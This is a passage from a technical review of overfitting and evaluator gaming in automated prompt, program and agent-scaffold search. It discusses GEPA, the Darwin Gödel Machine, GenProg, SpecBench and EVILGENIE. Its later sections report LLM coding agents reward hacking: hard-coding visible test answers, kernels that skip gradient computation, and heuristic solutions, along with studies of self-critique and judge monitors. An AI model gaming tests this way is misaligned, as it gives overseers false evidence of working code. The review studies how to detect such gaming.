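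In one run, the task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GRACE raised the validation score from 89.3% to 94.6% in three steps. The next revisions added detailed rules about opinions, conditionals and pronouns, and scored lower. Compression removed most of the detail without changing the score of 94.6%, and a later revision of the shorter prompt reached 96.4%. These scores differ by multiples of about 1.8 points, as they would if the validation set had only 56 questions, so the run illustrates the method but is only weak evidence that it works.

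GRACE's results across several tasks are stronger. It averaged 94.1% on five difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 89.4% for the best of four other optimizers, and generated at most 80 prompts while the others generated about 300. When Shi and colleagues removed compression on a question-classification task, the score stalled early while the prompt kept growing. However, they tested this on only one task, and compression is only one of several differences between GRACE and the other optimizers.

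GRACE avoids one problem with a constant size penalty because it doesn't penalize a longer prompt while the prompt is improving. But it rejects every revision that leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't allow the gradual accumulation that +c-Majority requires. It depends on the LLM to add a complete improvement in one edit.

### What to count in an agent's scaffold

Fu and colleagues leave agent instructions to future work. A scaffold is also harder to measure than a prompt. In GP, node count is a reasonable proxy for the compute needed to run a program, but a scaffold's size and the compute it uses can be almost unrelated. A few lines that make an agent retry a task up to three times can triple its model calls, while a thousand lines of code that never run use no compute during the task.

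The number of files is the least useful measure, because merging two files lowers it without simplifying anything. The number of tools is better, since each tool adds a description to the prompt and another option to choose from, but an agent can combine five tools into one with five modes. Prompt tokens affect the cost of every call. Lines of code matter mainly when the agent edits itself, because the model has to search through them.

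Total tokens and model calls per task, recorded during the benchmark, measure how much compute the scaffold uses. The amount of code and prompt text measures how much material there is to work through when editing the scaffold later. Combining the two into a single penalty would require an arbitrary weighting, so it is safer to treat them as separate objectives.

The covariant penalty is poorly suited to this setting even with a good measure of size, because it requires a reliable estimate of how size and fitness vary together. The main DGM run produced only about 40 working agents and scored many of them on 60 tasks or fewer. At a success rate of 50%, a score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. This noise also makes breaking ties by size less reliable, since two agents with the same score may differ considerably in ability.

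### Deleting components and retesting

If penalties during the search are unreliable, one can instead simplify the finished agent by deleting a tool, an instruction or a checking step, rerunning the benchmark, and leaving the component out if the score holds. This is the closest equivalent to Banzhaf and Bakurov's exact simplification of GP trees, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Their method preserved individual predictions, whereas an agent can keep the same benchmark score while failing some tasks it used to solve and solving others it used to fail. It is therefore better to compare results task by task.

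Retesting is also expensive. At the DGM's price of about $350 for 60 tasks, testing 20 deletions on 200 tasks each would cost roughly $23,000, slightly more than the original search. With 200 tasks per version, the difference between two independent scores near 50% would still have a standard error of 5 points. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise, but a component that adds one or two points would still be hard to detect. Ordinary software tools can find some unused functions and files for much less money, so the expensive tests are best reserved for components that run.

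Testing each deletion only against the original agent can also give the wrong answer. If two checks catch the same mistake, deleting either one has no effect, but deleting both lets the mistake through. Making deletions cumulatively and retesting after each one avoids this problem. The opposite problem arises when two components work only as a pair. Deleting either one makes both look essential, so the test has to remove them together.

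The most serious risk is deleting something that the benchmark never tests. A check that stops an agent from overwriting a user's files may not affect any score, so a search for unnecessary components would remove it. Before deleting such a check, developers need a test of the situation it was written for.

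## Overfitting to the test cases used for selection

Even for behaviour that the benchmark tests, a high score on the cases used for selection may not carry over to new cases. This overfitting has two causes.

A candidate may encode the answers to particular test cases. Suppose a program must return the median of three numbers, and one test case is 2, 6, 8. A line that returns 6 whenever the first number is 2 passes that case but fails on most other inputs that begin with 2. The narrow rules that build up in long prompts work in much the same way.

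A candidate may also score well by luck. An agent's score on 50 tasks depends partly on which tasks were chosen and on randomness in the model's output. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of many agents will tend to keep one whose score was raised by luck. That agent's code may contain nothing specific to those tasks, so reading it would not reveal the problem.

### How much luck adds to the best score

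Suppose a search produces 80 agents, and each has a 40% chance of solving any given task, so none is better than the others. If each attempts 50 tasks, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. Most agents will score between 33% and 47%, but the search keeps the best one. The scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and the largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

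40% + 2.43 × 6.9% ≈ 57%

An exact calculation with the binomial distribution also gives 57%. On new tasks, the winning agent would fall back to about 40%.

With 200 tasks per agent, the standard deviation drops to 3.5 points and the expected best score to 48%. The number of agents matters less. Even with 800 agents, each tested on 50 tasks, the expected best score would be only about 62%.

The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, which is unrealistic for a self-modifying agent. A child shares most of its parent's code, so the two will often succeed or fail on the same tasks. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the excess over 40% is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score on 50 tasks is 52%.

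Shared tasks can cause a different error. If the 50 tasks are easier than the rest of the benchmark, all 80 scores will be too high. Running the starting agent on both the subset and the full benchmark can reveal this.

Real agents also differ in ability, so a winning score is usually part skill and part luck. If ability and luck both vary normally, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average agent that is real is

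variance in ability / (variance in ability + variance from luck)

In this example, luck alone gives scores on 50 tasks a standard deviation of 6.9 points. If the agents' true success rates vary by the same amount, half of the winner's lead is real. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, about 8% of the lead is real.

### Evolved formulas and evolved patches

In curve fitting, an evolved program can go badly wrong between two fitness cases. The worked example of GP near the start used 21 values of x, spaced 0.1 apart, and the target x² + x + 1. Suppose evolution produced

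x² + x + 1 + 0.0001/(x − 0.05)

Its total error over the 21 cases is less than 0.01, which would look excellent, but it is wrong by 1 when x is 0.0501 and undefined when x is 0.05. Dabhi and Chaudhary point out that discarding programs with undefined outputs on the training data doesn't prevent this. Interval arithmetic can, because it calculates the range of values each node could produce from the ranges of its inputs. It therefore detects that x − 0.05 can reach zero, even though no fitness case makes it zero.

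Dabhi and Chaudhary also describe a way to measure overfitting during a run by comparing the current gap between training and test fitness with the gap for the best program found so far. A program that sets a new best on the test data counts as not overfitting, however much better its training score is. This measure helps in deciding when to stop a search, but the simple gap between the two scores is more useful for deciding how far to discount a published result.

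Automated program repair provides some of the clearest evidence on overfitting in GP. GenProg, a well-known repair system, takes a faulty C program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It evolves patches that delete code or copy code from elsewhere in the program. A patch's fitness is a weighted count of the tests it passes, and the run stops when a patch passes them all. GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software.

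*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked those patches. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave correct outputs even on the test suite's own inputs. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program had exited normally, so these failures came from a faulty evaluator, not from overfitting. For the other 18 defects, GenProg had found patches that gave correct outputs on every test input, but it had a correct patch for only 2 of them. The patches for the other 16 had overfitted.

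Of the 110 patches that gave correct outputs on the test inputs, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. If a feature fails one test and no other test uses it, removing it makes the program pass every test. Some of these patches also removed checks and introduced security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues then built a much simpler system, Kali, which could only remove functionality. It found patches that passed every test for 27 defects, and correct patches for 3.

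They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and with new tests that exposed the faulty patches. It then produced no patches, so the better tests had ruled out wrong patches without helping the search find correct ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that correct patches may have been outside GenProg's search space. Most of the defects also had just one failing test, so the score did not measure partial progress toward a fix.

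*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, reports a more controlled experiment on small programs. It used 998 buggy student versions of six programs from an introductory C course. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one suite of 6 to 9 tests from the specification. The researchers produced the other, of 6 to 10 tests, mostly with an automatic tool, to cover every branch of a reference solution. They gave a repair system one suite and checked its patches with the other.

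The patches often broke behaviour the first suite did not cover, and they were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests a program passed. When a program already passed most tests, the repair systems were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Suites with higher coverage led to better patches. Trimming patches to the smallest version that still worked did not reduce overfitting, which agrees with the earlier evidence that controlling size is not enough.

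Smith and colleagues found that the students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs, and that the automated systems did no worse. A person who sees only which tests fail has some of the same difficulty as an automated search. The students were beginners working on tiny programs, so the comparison may not extend to professional developers.

The experiment also included TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits and has no evolving population, and its patches overfitted too. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues) found the same problem in systems that derive repairs by analysing what the program computes, without random edits. These results support the prediction that overfitting does not depend on blind variation.

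### The Darwin Gödel Machine on new tasks

The DGM's second experiment directly tests overfitting in a self-modifying agent. It used a random subset of 50 Polyglot tasks for selection. Zhang and colleagues later ran the starting agent and the best evolved agent on the full benchmark. They also tested evolved agents on the benchmark not used to evolve them, and with different models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

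| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | The 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot | Full Polyglot benchmark | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |

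The starting agent did about equally well on the 50 tasks and the full benchmark, so the subset was not unusually easy for it. The evolved agent gained 24.0 points on the subset but 16.5 on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks, so the gain on new tasks was probably slightly smaller.

Luck could explain the whole 7.3-point gap, even if the agent's code had not become specialized to those 50 tasks. For an agent that solves 30.7% of tasks, a score based on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.5 points. An agent chosen in advance would beat its true rate by at least 7.3 points about one time in eight, and the best scorer among many agents would do so more often.

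The other results show that much of the improvement was general. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the one evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Evolving on Polyglot added only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, whereas evolving on SWE-bench had added 30. One possible reason is that most Polyglot tasks involve writing a single file, while SWE-bench tasks can require changes across a large project, so an agent can do well on Polyglot without the better editing tools that help on SWE-bench.

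Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the search that used only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the main run's agent and worse on other languages, but it still did much better on those languages than the starting agent.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" concludes that the DGM's improvements reflect general skill and not overfitting. The evidence supports the claim about general skill, but an agent can improve in general and still have an inflated score on the tasks used to select it. Selection probably inflated the DGM's 50.0% on SWE-bench, but only a little, because the figure is based on 200 tasks and only agents that ranked in the top two attempted them all. The tests with other models used the benchmark on which the agent had evolved, so they show that its gains did not depend on one model but provide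 little evidence about new tasks.

### Public and private scores in program search

The programming-contest problems in the EvoTrace dataset have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which the contest site AtCoder uses for final judging. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs on the private tests and converted the results into AtCoder's rating points. They counted a search as overfitting if its final program had a better public score than the starting program but a worse private rating.

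This criterion is strict, since a search that gained 1,000 points in public and only 10 in private would not meet it. Even so, 9 of the 30 pairings of framework and problem did. The private rating rose in another 9 and did not change in the remaining 12, so in 21 of the 30 pairings a better public score did not lead to a better private rating.

According to the main text, two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by the counts in an appendix, three did. EvoX overfitted on 3 of 8 problems, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9, ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6 and GEPA on 1 of 7. The severity also varied widely. Two of the nine losses were negligible, at 1 and 3 rating points, and the three largest were 489, 1,610 and 1,995.

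On the problem ahc024, the private rating of OpenEvolve's program rose by 1,606 points, while that of ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610. On ahc027, three of the four frameworks ended with a lower rating. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does. That is plausible, but one result for each pairing of framework and problem is not enough to distinguish a framework's tendencies from the luck of a single run.

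The size of the largest losses suggests a cause other than gradual tuning to the public tests. A program that crashes or runs out of time on a few private inputs could lose much of its score at once. Pelleriti and colleagues do not trace the causes, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check against the scores on individual private tests.

### Prompt optimizers on new tasks

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and a second optimizer, SkillOpt, on two open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt edits a file of advice, called a skill, which the model receives with each task. It keeps an edit only if the score on a set of selection tasks goes up. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several of the ten paragraphs supplied, and MATH-500, which contains competition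 problems.

For each benchmark, the optimizers had 150 training tasks and up to 100 tasks for selection. The final test used 500 other questions for HotpotQA and 250 other problems for MATH-500. The table gives changes in percentage points. Changes on the selection tasks are measured from the starting prompt or skill, and changes on the test tasks are measured from a one-line prompt. GEPA's selection score combined accuracy with correct formatting and successful calls, so the direction of a change in that score is more informative than its exact size.

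| Benchmark | Model | Optimizer | Change on selection tasks | Change on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | GEPA | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | GEPA | 0 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | GEPA | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | GEPA | +5.1 | +7.6 |
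| MATH-500 | Qwen | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 |

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 held up with both models. On HotpotQA, neither optimizer beat the one-line prompt with either model. GEPA's zeros for Qwen there mean it kept the starting prompt. Both of SkillOpt's HotpotQA losses remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

To estimate how much improvement luck alone would produce in the DeepSeek runs, Giummarra and colleagues simulated a search in which no candidate was really better. They took the difference between the selected candidate and the starting one on each task, shifted these differences so that they averaged zero, and flipped their signs at random. They simulated as many candidates as the optimizer had tried, kept the best one, and repeated the process 20,000 times.

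SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 MATH-500 problems. In simulations where no edit made a real improvement, the median gain was 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 that SkillOpt found. GEPA also gained 6.0 points, but it compared only three candidates on 100 problems, and chance alone produced a gain above 4.9 points in only 5% of simulations. Only GEPA's gain was therefore hard to explain by chance, and it was also the one that held up.

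Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 15.6-point gain with Qwen on HotpotQA, because 95% of lucky gains in the corresponding DeepSeek simulation were below 9.1 points. Qwen scored 62.0% on the selection tasks with SkillOpt's starting skill, but 82.2% on the test tasks with the one-line prompt. A difference that large suggests that the optimizer's runs differed in some way from the final test, so part of the gain may have come from correcting a problem that the test did not have. In an earlier run, SkillOpt wrote a different skill for Qwen and lost only 0.3 points on the test.

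The skill that SkillOpt wrote for DeepSeek on MATH-500 contained some sound general strategies, but also a fact about distances in a regular octahedron and a special case for an 8-15-17 right triangle. Giummarra and colleagues attribute both to specific training problems. On HotpotQA, the harmful edit was an instruction to include qualifying phrases, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the expected answer was "8,211". Such phrases presumably matched a few of the selection answers, but they made answers too long on the test.

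A prompt can also generalize to new tasks without improving the model's reasoning. With DeepSeek, GEPA's prompt changed the score from wrong to right on 18 of the 250 MATH-500 test problems and from right to wrong on 4. On 12 of the 18, the model had previously run out of tokens before giving a final answer. On the other 6, its answer had been mathematically right but in a format the scorer rejected. Finishing within the token limit is useful on any task, but the formatting gains depend on this scorer. Testing on new problems from the same benchmark cannot reveal that dependence because the same scorer grades them.

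Selecting better prompts is harder when scores vary more from randomness in the model's responses than from real differences in quality between prompts. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both sources of variation by sampling 16 prompts and generating 128 responses to each question with each prompt. The real differences were larger than the randomness on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but smaller on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Prompt optimization improved results on IFBench but not on AIME.

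Suppose an optimizer scores prompts on 30 AIME problems, with one response to each, and the model solves about half. Randomness in the responses then gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points. If the prompts' true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the earlier formula implies that only about 5% of the best prompt's lead comes from a higher true success rate, and the rest is noise.

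Adding more problems reduces this noise, but Gao and colleagues found that it can also reduce the real differences between prompts. One prompt may do better than another on one mathematical problem and worse on a different one, so the differences cancel out in the average. A larger set gives a more accurate score for each prompt but may make the best prompt harder to identify.

### Do likely prompts generalize better?

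Prompts arguably should overfit less than GP's programs, because an LLM proposes fluent text that suits the task, and such text is a tiny fraction of the token strings an optimizer could in principle produce. A search with fewer possible results has fewer chances to find one that scores well only by luck. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses this idea to derive limits on how much worse a prompt can do on new cases than on those used to select it.

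They build on a standard result from learning theory. For a single prompt, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ error on the sample + √[(−ln P + ln(m/δ)) / 2m]

P is the probability that an LLM assigns to the prompt, and m is the number of examples in the sample. The formula depends on P because the probabilities of all prompts add up to at most 1. No more than 1/P prompts can be as likely as this one, so when P is high, there are few such prompts.

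The experiment covered one task, deciding whether an online comment is hate speech. One version of the optimizer minimized the upper limit itself and found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a log-probability of −17.4. At most about 36 million prompts can be that likely. Another version minimized errors on the sample and found a long question listing characteristics such as race and religion, with a log-probability of −83.3. At most about 10³⁶ prompts can be as likely as this one. With 160 examples and δ at 0.1, the formula adds 28 percentage points to the short prompt's error and 53 to the long one's.

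Madras and colleagues used a variant of the formula, which guaranteed an error rate of at most 46.8% for the short prompt. The prompt's error rate on the test was 11.2%. The guarantee is valid but barely informative, because a coin flip would be wrong 50% of the time. For the long prompt, the upper limit was 163%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

The argument applies to prompt optimizers in general only if several premises hold. One is that an LLM would assign optimized prompts a high probability. That was true when the optimizer was rewarded for producing such prompts, but most optimizers aren't rewarded this way. TextGrad's prompts grew to 351 tokens in the prompt-length experiments described earlier. Even if an LLM gave each token an average log-probability of −1, which is generous compared with "Is this hate speech?", the formula would require about 18,000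 examples to keep the added error to 10 points. Prompt optimizers typically use a few hundred at most. An agent's codebase is far longer than these prompts, so it would require even more examples at the same average log-probability.

The LLM's probabilities also must not depend on the cases that measure the error. GEPA shows its editing model the tasks that went wrong. A model that has just read a problem about an octahedron will assign a high probability to a rule about octahedra, so a fluent prompt can still encode the case. The mathematics allows the probabilities to depend on one set of examples if a separate set measures the error. GEPA's validation set comes close to being such a separate set, but its scores also influence which prompts the optimizer edits next.

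Another premise is that more probable prompts do better on new cases, and the results give this some support. The long prompt's error rose from 8.7% on the sample to 14.1% on the test, while the short one's fell from 13.1% to 11.2%. But the lowest test error, 10.4%, came from a different prompt with a weaker guarantee (69.5%), so the guarantee did not rank prompts correctly. The long prompt's test error was also close to a handwritten question's 14.5%, so a meaningless guarantee is not a sign of severe overfitting.

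Gao and colleagues provide stronger practical evidence that prompts can generalize from very little data. Their method, p1, selects the problems on which success rates vary most between prompts. Training on just two AIME problems produced a prompt that improved results on other reasoning benchmarks and with a larger model, even though a prompt could easily hold the answers to both problems. One reason may be that the model writing the prompts learned from their scores, whereas GEPA's also reads a record of each failure, so it has more opportunity to copy details.

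A bound based on the number of candidates may give a better guarantee than one based on the likelihood of their text. If an optimizer writes k prompts without using the validation set and then picks the best on n validation tasks, a similar formula limits the shortfall on new tasks to √[ln(k/δ) / 2n]. For 9 prompts and 100 tasks, with δ at 0.1, that is 15 percentage points, regardless of how long or strange the prompts are. GEPA does not quite meet the condition that prompts be written without using the validation set, either. Both formulas apply only to new tasks of the same kind, scored in the same way.

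## High scores from flaws in a fixed evaluator

Some of GEPA's gains on MATH-500 came from satisfying a scorer that was strict about format. A flawed scorer can also reward a program that does nothing useful. Suppose a program has to sort lists of numbers, and the scorer accepts any output whose numbers are in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass on every input, including new ones, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

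Evaluator gaming means earning a high score by a route that the evaluator rewards but its designer did not intend. The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate into a score, including the cases, the scoring code and any judge model. Rescoring the candidate on new cases of the same kind, with the same scoring rule, distinguishes gaming from overfitting. If the score drops, the candidate had overfitted, and if the score holds but the candidate still doesn't do the job, it is gaming the evaluator. Whether it does the job requires a separate check, such as reading its code or, for a sorting program, comparing its output with a correctly sorted list.

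This test does not depend on motive. A program that stores the expected answers to the visible cases counts as overfitting, even if it looks like deliberate cheating, because it fails on new cases. The empty-list program counts as gaming even if random edits produced it. Researchers who study LLM agents often call both faults "reward hacking", so it takes some work to tell how much of a published reward-hacking rate is gaming.

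### Cases from digital evolution

The sorting example really happened. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms. In one account, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, the program-repair system, on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time. In another GenProg experiment, the score included a limit on processor time. Some of the evolved programs slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

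Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. At first, a creature's fitness was the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some extremely tall creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. Watching them showed that each was a long pole with large blocks on top, and that it scored by toppling head first so that its foot swung high into the air.

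In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, which was suspicious for such a difficult problem. The evolutionary algorithm had no apparent bug, but the evolved software was applying forces too large for the simulator to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

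Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks that could learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison, so they rewarded networks for eating the food. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of what had worked last time. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order.

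This last example shows that the test for gaming depends on what counts as a new case of the same kind. If the new objects also alternate, the networks keep their high scores and the fault is gaming, but if the new cases include shuffled orders, the scores collapse and the fault is overfitting. A developer has to decide which conditions may vary before applying the test.

The collection doesn't show how often these exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", and it includes no count of runs in which nothing went wrong. They think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers reward and what they want, but they are judging from experience. The collection also omits any exploit that no one noticed. Implausibly good scores exposed the jumping and braking exploits, but an exploit that raised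 a score by 5% would have been much less likely to attract attention.

### How often a measured gain is real

To estimate how often reward hacking occurs, researchers need a second measurement that the search does not use. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues took this approach in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they reprint in *SpecBench* (2026). An LLM agent edited code for 100 steps, guided by a public score. The researchers then measured the result with a private score meant to be closer to real use. They recorded reward hacking whenever the public score had improved and the private score had not.

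Zhao and colleagues used two benchmarks. Each of the 43 KernelBench tasks is to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that carries out a single step of a neural network's computation. The public score was the kernel's speed when run on its own, relative to a reference version. For the private score, they put the kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained. The ten ALE-Bench tasks are optimization problems such as scheduling and packing. For these, the public score came from a limited set of test instances and the private score from the full hidden set.

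The public score improved without the private score improving in 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench ones. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025.

These figures include more than evaluator gaming. The private cases in ALE-Bench are the same kind as the public ones, and Zhao and colleagues describe reward hacking there as overfitting to the public set. The 46.8% therefore also supports the previous section's conclusions, but it can't be used to estimate gaming.

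The KernelBench figure combines several faults. Zhao and colleagues mention kernels that don't compute the gradients needed for training. This is gaming, because such a kernel would keep its speed advantage on any new input if the scoring rule stayed the same. They also mention kernels that suit only a narrow range of input shapes. Testing them on new shapes would reveal the overfitting.

A third possibility is that the kernel really is faster, without any exploit, but the effect on training time is too small to measure reliably. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and a small measurement error could make that look like no gain. The study would record this as reward hacking. So the 73.8% is best read as how often a faster kernel failed to make training faster, for any reason.

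Zhao and colleagues also report a rise from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. They call this the percentage of reward hacking in the abstract, but in the main text they describe it as the difference between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain, so it is not directly comparable with the 73.8%. Part of the rise is expected, because a task can count only once the agent has found a public gain, and more tasks reach that point as the search goes on. Even so, private gains fell further behind public gains. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the legitimate improvements and that later steps increasingly select exploits.

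*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found the opposite trend. It followed a line of agents that rewrote their own scaffolds and tested them on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training setting, using a design based on that of Zhao and colleagues. Later agents hacked less often than earlier ones. The paper does not identify which rewrites caused the change.

The two results are compatible because the searches selected for different things. In the work by Zhao and colleagues, each step was meant to raise the same public score that the exploits raised. The self-rewriting agents were selected on tasks other than kernel engineering, so selection did not directly favour exploits in kernels. Better general habits, such as checking work more carefully, could have carried over to kernel engineering, but so could changes unrelated to honesty.

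### Asking the agent to check itself

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether self-critique would help. At certain points, they gave the model the search history, including code changes and scores, and asked it to judge whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it found a likely exploit, later prompts included a warning, but the score did not change. The table gives the percentage of optimizations recorded as reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

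| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best public score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

On KernelBench, reviewing 15% of steps cut the rate by 17 points, while reviewing 10% or 20% had no useful effect. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting would work, so that result deserves little trust until someone repeats it. Reviewing each new record score makes more sense, because a sudden jump may come from an exploit. This method gave the best result on KernelBench but the worst on ALE-Bench.

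One possible reason for the difference is that an exploit in a kernel is often visible in the code, while overfitting to a set of scheduling problems may consist of reasonable-looking settings that happen to suit those problems. With only ten ALE-Bench tasks, the difference could also be due to chance. The hacking rate also has a weakness as a measure here, because it falls if self-critique makes an agent so cautious that it finds fewer public gains, even if the agent produces no more real improvements.

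### Larger programs and thinner tests

An evaluator can also be too narrow because it tests each part of a program separately. SpecBench measures this problem on 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which cover a single feature. The held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. SpecBench's measure is the gap between the two pass rates, visible minus held-out.

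Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. At the 90th percentile, which describes runs with unusually large gaps between visible and held-out scores, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). Length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

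Sparser test coverage on the long tasks may explain much of the trend. The short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, so coverage falls from about ten tests per thousand lines to about one. The number of possible interactions between features also grows faster than the number of features, since 10 features form 45 pairs and 30 form 435. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation. A user who wrote tests in proportion to the program's size might see a much weaker trend.

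However, adding tests does not always narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. On several other tasks it hardly changed. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that can build a feature but has had no signal to do so, and that some combinations are hard to get right.

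Deliberate exploits were rare among the inspected programs. The most common failure was a program that handled each feature separately. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It would probably have passed new tests of single features too, so the scoring had rewarded an incomplete design. Nothing suggests that the agent set out to exploit the scoring.

The most blatant exploit was a "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the held-out tests. Since it would fail on any new program, it counts as overfitting by the criterion used here. The same search had already produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but it selected the stored answers because they had the higher visible score.

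A gap between visible and held-out test scores does not always reflect reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does, because a genuine solution would pass both sets, but one of their own examples is an exception. They tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench during development. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the difference came from accepting invalid programs. The test suite that guided its development contained only valid programs, which is a serious omission but closer to an ordinary gap in testing than to a hack.

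### Held-out tests against judges

Reading a program might expose gaming that new test cases cannot. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared the two approaches on 154 difficult programming-contest problems. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and also gave each final program to an LLM judge along with the problem statement. The judge classified the program as a legitimate attempt, a reward hack or a heuristic solution, which works on many test cases without solving the general problem.

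On the 145 clearly specified problems, agents rarely hard-coded answers. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 did so on 0.7%, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 on 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. Claude Code also submitted heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the problems. One of these solutions tried every possibility for small inputs and returned zero for large ones.

Held-out tests produced errors in both directions. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test, and four of these were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, visible and held-out. As in the sorting problem, though less obviously, a flawed program can pass because of how the test inputs are chosen. If the correct answer to most large test inputs is zero, a program that always returns zero for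 large inputs will also pass most new inputs drawn in the same way.

A GPT-5 judge did better. On the clearly specified problems, it wrongly flagged one legitimate program and missed none of the known cases. The judge can succeed where held-out tests fail because it compares the code with the written problem instead of relying on the benchmark's inputs. But the known cases were only those that at least one automatic method had flagged and a person had confirmed, so an exploit that escaped every method would not count as a miss. The judges also had only about a dozen real cases to find.

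Contest programs are short, which makes them easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that in ImpossibleBench, a separate benchmark, judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks, which involve much larger codebases. If a judge's verdict affects which candidates survive a search, the judge becomes part of the evaluator, and selection will favour any program it wrongly approves.

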